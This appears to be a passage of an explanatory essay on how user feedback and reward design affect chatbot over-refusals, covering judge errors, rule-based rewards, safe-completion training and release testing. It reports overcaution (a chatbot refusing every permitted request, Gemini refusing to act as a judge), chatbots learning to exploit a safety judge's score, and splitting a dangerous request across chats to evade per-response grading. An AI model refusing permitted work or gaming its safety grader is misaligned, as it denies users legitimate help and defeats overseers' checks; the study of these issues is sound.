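Suppose users complain about 1,000 refusals, of which 300 were justified and 700 over-refusals. The judge labels 95% of the justified refusals as justified, but also 30% of the over-refusals. Of the 495 refusals it labels justified, 210, or 42%, are over-refusals. If the developer trains the next chatbot on these labels and then builds the next judge from that chatbot, the error can grow with every cycle.

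A cautious model may even refuse to act as a judge. Feldmann, Gosain and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare how strictly chatbots moderated their responses. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes tools for getting around internet censorship, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt to use it as a judge, while GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the task.

Developers can use a judge that has not learned to refuse. Mu and colleagues graded responses with a model trained only to be helpful, and found it more precise at spotting forbidden content. *OR-Bench* had a lightly moderated model answer suspicious requests to check whether the answers themselves were harmful. For example, a list of illegal trading methods is ordinary legal information, even if the request for it sounds suspicious.

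The grader also has to be capable enough to judge responses accurately. Mu and colleagues tested how well graders of four sizes could tell whether simple statements about a response were true, and accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. Chatbots trained with small graders mostly learned to refuse, and over-refusals declined as grader size increased.

Judges also make the opposite mistake. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request in Telugu for ways to run a fake video advertisement with a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model gave a step-by-step procedure with a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the response because of that section.

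Adding judges helps less than it might seem because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3, a different safety classifier, missed 15 of those 30, when about three would be expected if its errors were independent of Jev's. In a later sample of ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, other language models, including leading ones, caught at most one.

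A developer therefore needs a set of refusals labelled by people who know the policy, with both justified refusals and over-refusals well represented. The developer can then measure separately how often the judge marks justified refusals as bad and over-refusals as good, since a single accuracy figure could hide either error. The check is also cheap to repeat when a new version of the judge comes out. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 test items with an updated Jev for 14 cents and found that 29 confident misses remained.

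### Reason menus and human review

Developers can use the thumbs-down form to ask users what went wrong. If the form offers "refused something it should answer" and "didn't know the answer" as separate choices, developers can tell the programmer's complaint about killing a process from the tenant's complaint about the phone call. They can then check the first against policy and leave the second out of training on refusals.

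The menu of reasons can't distinguish the programmer from the fraudster, because both will say that the model should have answered. Developers can use it to sort complaints for review, but using the reasons directly as training labels would again penalize justified refusals. There seems to be no published test of whether such menus improve the labels on refusals. Many users will presumably skip the extra step, and those who complete it may be unusually angry or conscientious.

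Human reviewers can settle cases that a menu or judge cannot, but they can read only a fraction of the complaints. If a provider receives 20,000 complaints about refusals in a week, it can estimate the share of over-refusals to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400. To find which subjects the model refuses too often, the provider has to sample each subject separately. The reviewed cases can also provide the clean labels that Pan and colleagues' method requires.

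Reviewers need detailed instructions. When judging responses to requests about self-harm, some annotators in an experiment by Mu and colleagues favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline, which is of no use to people elsewhere. The researchers describe weekly audits to find gaps in the instructions. Fixing a gap can mean discarding labels or collecting them again.

### Scoring safety by written rules

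A developer can also leave users' ratings as they are and score safety separately. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2024, turn a written policy into a reward. The policy assigns each type of request to one of three responses: a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal for someone in distress, or an answer. The researchers broke these down into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is:

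R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a number from the grader, usually the probability that a particular statement is true, and each w is its weight. The researchers generated four responses to each request, ranging from ideal to forbidden, and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked them as the policy required. People had to label only 518 responses by hand, and the researchers used these to improve the grader's instructions.

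The researchers trained and compared three large chatbots. The first two columns of figures come from human evaluation of mixed requests, and the last comes from 790 real prompts that a moderation tool had marked unsafe.

| Safety training | Responses free of forbidden content | Permitted requests answered | Free of forbidden content on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
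| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules prevented most of the forbidden content and added few over-refusals. The chatbot trained on human labels was even safer, but it refused about 15% of permitted requests. The chatbot trained on rules still gave forbidden content in about 4% of its responses to unsafe prompts, according to a grader that used the same statements as the training. The figure was between 4% and 5% when measured with two independent tools, so the result doesn't depend on the shared statements.

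An earlier attempt with human labels went much worse. The first chatbot trained on them refused every permitted request in the test. Only a third of the permitted requests in the training data came with an example of a bad response, so the reward model was trained on about three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. The safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the dataset by adding a refusal, marked as a bad response, to every permitted request.

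Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a reward that combines a model of human preferences with a separate "critic", a language model that grades responses against written criteria, so the reward doesn't depend on preferences alone. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training pairs that rank a safe response above an unsafe one when the request is harmful, and an answer above a refusal when the request is harmless. A reward model trained on such pairs can't do well by always favouring refusals or always favouring answers.

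A chatbot can still learn to exploit a safety score. Lee and colleagues trained chatbots with Jev's judgement as the reward and tracked how often Jev confidently rated harmful responses as safe. These errors became less common in all 11 runs where the reward was Jev's estimated probability that a response was safe, but more common in both runs where the researchers reduced that probability to a yes or no. Keeping the judge's uncertainty in the reward seems safer, although two runs on one small model are not much evidence.

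### Why a fixed weight can be outbid

A separate safety reward protects refusals only while it offsets what the model gains by complying. In the earlier example, complying earned 0.6 more than refusing, and a safety reward that subtracted 0.6 kept compliance at 5%. Suppose the developer later adds thumbs-up data that raises the advantage of complying to 0.9. With the safety reward unchanged and β still at 0.2, compliance would rise to 19%. If the advantage doubled to 1.2, compliance would reach 51%, the same as in the earlier example without a safety reward. Compliance would also rise if users became more enthusiastic about answers to forbidden requests.

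Rule-Based Rewards have this weakness too, because the researchers fitted the weights for use with a particular helpfulness model, aiming to score each better response at least one point above each worse one. If a new approval signal adds 1.5 points to a forbidden answer and nothing to the refusal, a refusal that led by one point now trails by half a point. The developer has to refit the weights whenever another reward changes, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. Choosing the weights by hand is riskier. When Mu and colleagues tried it, the chatbots generally refused more permitted requests.

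Another approach sets a limit on harm and lets the weight vary. *RISA* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score the cost of harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping the cost within a limit. In the usual form of this method, training maximises

helpfulness − λ × (average cost − limit)

and raises λ whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. If approval made complying twice as attractive, λ would rise until the refusals returned. The limit applies to an average, however, so a chatbot could meet it while treating a small group of users badly, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. It also depends on a cost model that recognises harm in the conversations that users actually have, which neither the safety data in those simulations nor Meta's safety reward covered.

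A developer can also keep users' approval out of the reward, as Meta did in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026). The paper describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the chat. Meta found these models unsuitable as direct rewards, partly because users often left a useful clarifying question unrated and rated only the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favoured long responses over questions. Meta now uses the predictions only as extra scores when it ranks candidate responses to train on. This limits how far the chatbot can exploit them, but if the ranking favours compliance, the chosen responses will still contain fewer refusals.

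### Rewarding the most helpful safe response

Users complain about refusals partly because they get nothing from them. If a chatbot can offer something useful without breaking the policy, it has less approval to gain by breaking it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which is based on this idea and was used for GPT-5.

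The older training taught models to decide from the request whether to answer or refuse, while safe-completion training judges the response. Yuan and colleagues show why the older method is brittle by comparing two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

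The model first learns from examples written with the policy at hand. They show it how to answer fully, give general guidance without usable details, or decline and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is:

r = h × s

The helpfulness score h and the safety score s run from 0 to 1. A response with a serious violation has an s of 0 and earns no reward, however helpful it is. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by giving a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

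Suppose a one-line refusal of the bank email scores 0.1 for helpfulness, and a refusal that explains how to recognise such emails scores 0.4. Both score 1 for safety, so multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.1 and 0.4. The email itself scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. Unlike a fixed penalty, a safety score of 0 can't be offset by a higher helpfulness score. But if the safety grader wrongly gives a detailed response 0.5, and that response scores 0.9 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.45, which is higher than the better refusal's 0.4. Adding users' approval outside the multiplication would also bring back the original problem, since the email could then get a reward above 0.

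Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The controlled pair were similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. A grader model marked each response safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and scored the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

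In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's purpose was unclear. Safety stayed about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and unclear requests and by more than a point for malicious ones. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on unclear requests and ten on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds of request.

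The large gain on malicious requests comes partly from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice at least one point more. The comparison by human reviewers is more informative. Three to five people read each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each response.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model |
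|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

The remaining mistakes were less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the share of responses that human reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

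These results are a good reason to change the response as well as the reward. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment also rated partial compliance well above a flat refusal, so a chatbot trained this way should get fewer complaints. But Yuan and colleagues did not measure thumbs-down ratings or retrain the finished models on users' feedback to see whether the safe behaviour lasted. The reward also scores one response at a time, so a person could ask for harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous procedure in separate chats, and each response might earn the full reward.

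### Teaching reasons instead of refusal phrases

The wording of refusals in the training data affects how a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split training examples into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason after it. A response that gives only the reason still withholds what the user wanted. For example, it might answer a question about blowing up a house by saying that doing so is illegal and could kill people.

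Four models were trained on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. In the last version, the reason for refusing named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of referring to "this kind of behaviour". The table shows how often two of the models answered requests from two harmful test sets and two sets of harmless requests that look risky.

| Model and training text | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest |
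|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, phrase and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reason names the act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, phrase and reason | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, reason only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B, reason names the act | 6% | 8% | 83% | 85% |

Removing the stock phrase raised the share of harmless requests that the models answered by 19 to 32 percentage points. Kim and Kim describe the effect on safety as small, and average results on four tests with manipulative prompts hardly changed. But Mistral went from answering none of the requests in MaliciousInstruct to answering 6%. Whether a developer accepts that increase may depend on how many attackers it expects among its users.

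The fixed opening itself seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests, nearly as few as with a refusal phrase. Varying the phrase helped, but not as much as leaving it out. In another test, they added a refusal phrase only to examples that contained the word "shoot", and the share of harmless requests with that word that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%.

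This may matter for user feedback too, because a reward model would have no stock phrase to associate with low ratings if refusals were explained in different words. Kim and Kim didn't train on ratings, so nobody has yet shown that refusals written this way are more likely to persist through such training.

### Testing both kinds of request before release

A developer can't rely on average approval to show whether these safeguards worked. If users approve of 80% of answers and 10% of refusals, a new version of a chatbot that refuses less often can get a higher average even if the refusals it dropped were justified.

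| Type of request | Share of requests | Old version refuses | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Permitted but risky-looking | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Forbidden | 1% | 95% | 60% |

Overall approval rises from 79.1% to 79.5%. Slightly less than half of the increase comes from fixing over-refusals, and the rest comes from answering forbidden requests. Per million requests, over-refusals fall from 4,000 to 1,000, but answers to forbidden requests rise from 500 to 4,000. A developer who looked only at approval would see a small improvement and miss the increase in answers to forbidden requests.

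Developers can see both changes by comparing the two versions on separate sets of forbidden and permitted requests. The permitted set should include requests that resemble forbidden ones, since almost any model will answer an obviously harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. Testing only the forbidden set would favour a chatbot that refuses everything, like the first one Mu and colleagues trained on human labels.

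Each request needs several responses, because a small change in the refusal rate can matter a great deal to someone who keeps retrying. If the refusal rate on a forbidden request falls from 99% to 97%, the chance of getting an answer within ten attempts rises from about 10% to 26%. Yuan and colleagues used four responses per prompt, and Mu and colleagues used five for the unsafe prompts. Four or five responses are enough to compare averages over many prompts, but too few to show that a model reliably refuses a particular request.

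AI developers should also run the test on the finished product. Feldmann, Gosain and colleagues found that Gemini and ChatGPT moderated sensitive statements more strictly on their websites than through the interfaces that software developers use. Testing the model alone could therefore miss over-refusals that users see.

### Using complaints to correct over-refusals

Discarding every complaint about a refusal would protect the justified ones, but it would also remove the evidence that some refusals are mistakes. In the court study, models refused 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries, although courts have to deal with descriptions of violence and abuse. A filter that treated any refusal of violent material as justified would discard a court translator's complaint. A reward model trained on data in which no refusal is marked bad can also learn to favour refusals everywhere, as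 OpenAI found with its unbalanced human labels.

OpenAI has reduced refusals in response to complaints. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (OpenAI, 3 March 2026) says the company had heard that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or sounded preachy. In one example, a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first said that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target at long range, then offered to explain the physics. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked for the arrow's weight and the distance. The older response was not a flat refusal, so a test that counted only flat refusals would have missed the problem.

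OpenAI said the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals", but gave no rate and did not explain how it collected the feedback or whether it trained on that feedback. It did publish safety results for the model, which show the share of responses without content that OpenAI's policy forbids.

| Subject | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
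| Non-violent wrongdoing | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Graphic violence | 88.9% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Hate | 95.9% | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Extremism | 100% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Biology | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on four subjects and better on three. The effort to reduce refusals may have caused the declines, but the two models could also differ in other ways, and the large improvement on non-violent wrongdoing is evidence against a general loss of restraint. OpenAI says it chose these prompts because its existing models handled them badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

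A developer should compare more than two versions. On hate, GPT-5.3 Instant looks slightly better than its predecessor but scores nine points below the model before that. On graphic violence, each version did worse than the last. Small declines at each release can add up to a large one, so the developer also needs a fixed minimum score for each subject.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the model, with web access, made 22.5% fewer false claims when tested on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A developer could use complaints about refusals in the same way. Users would flag requests for review, and reviewers would decide under the policy which ones the next model should answer. They would add the programmer's question about killing a process to the permitted requests and the fraudster's bank email to the forbidden ones.
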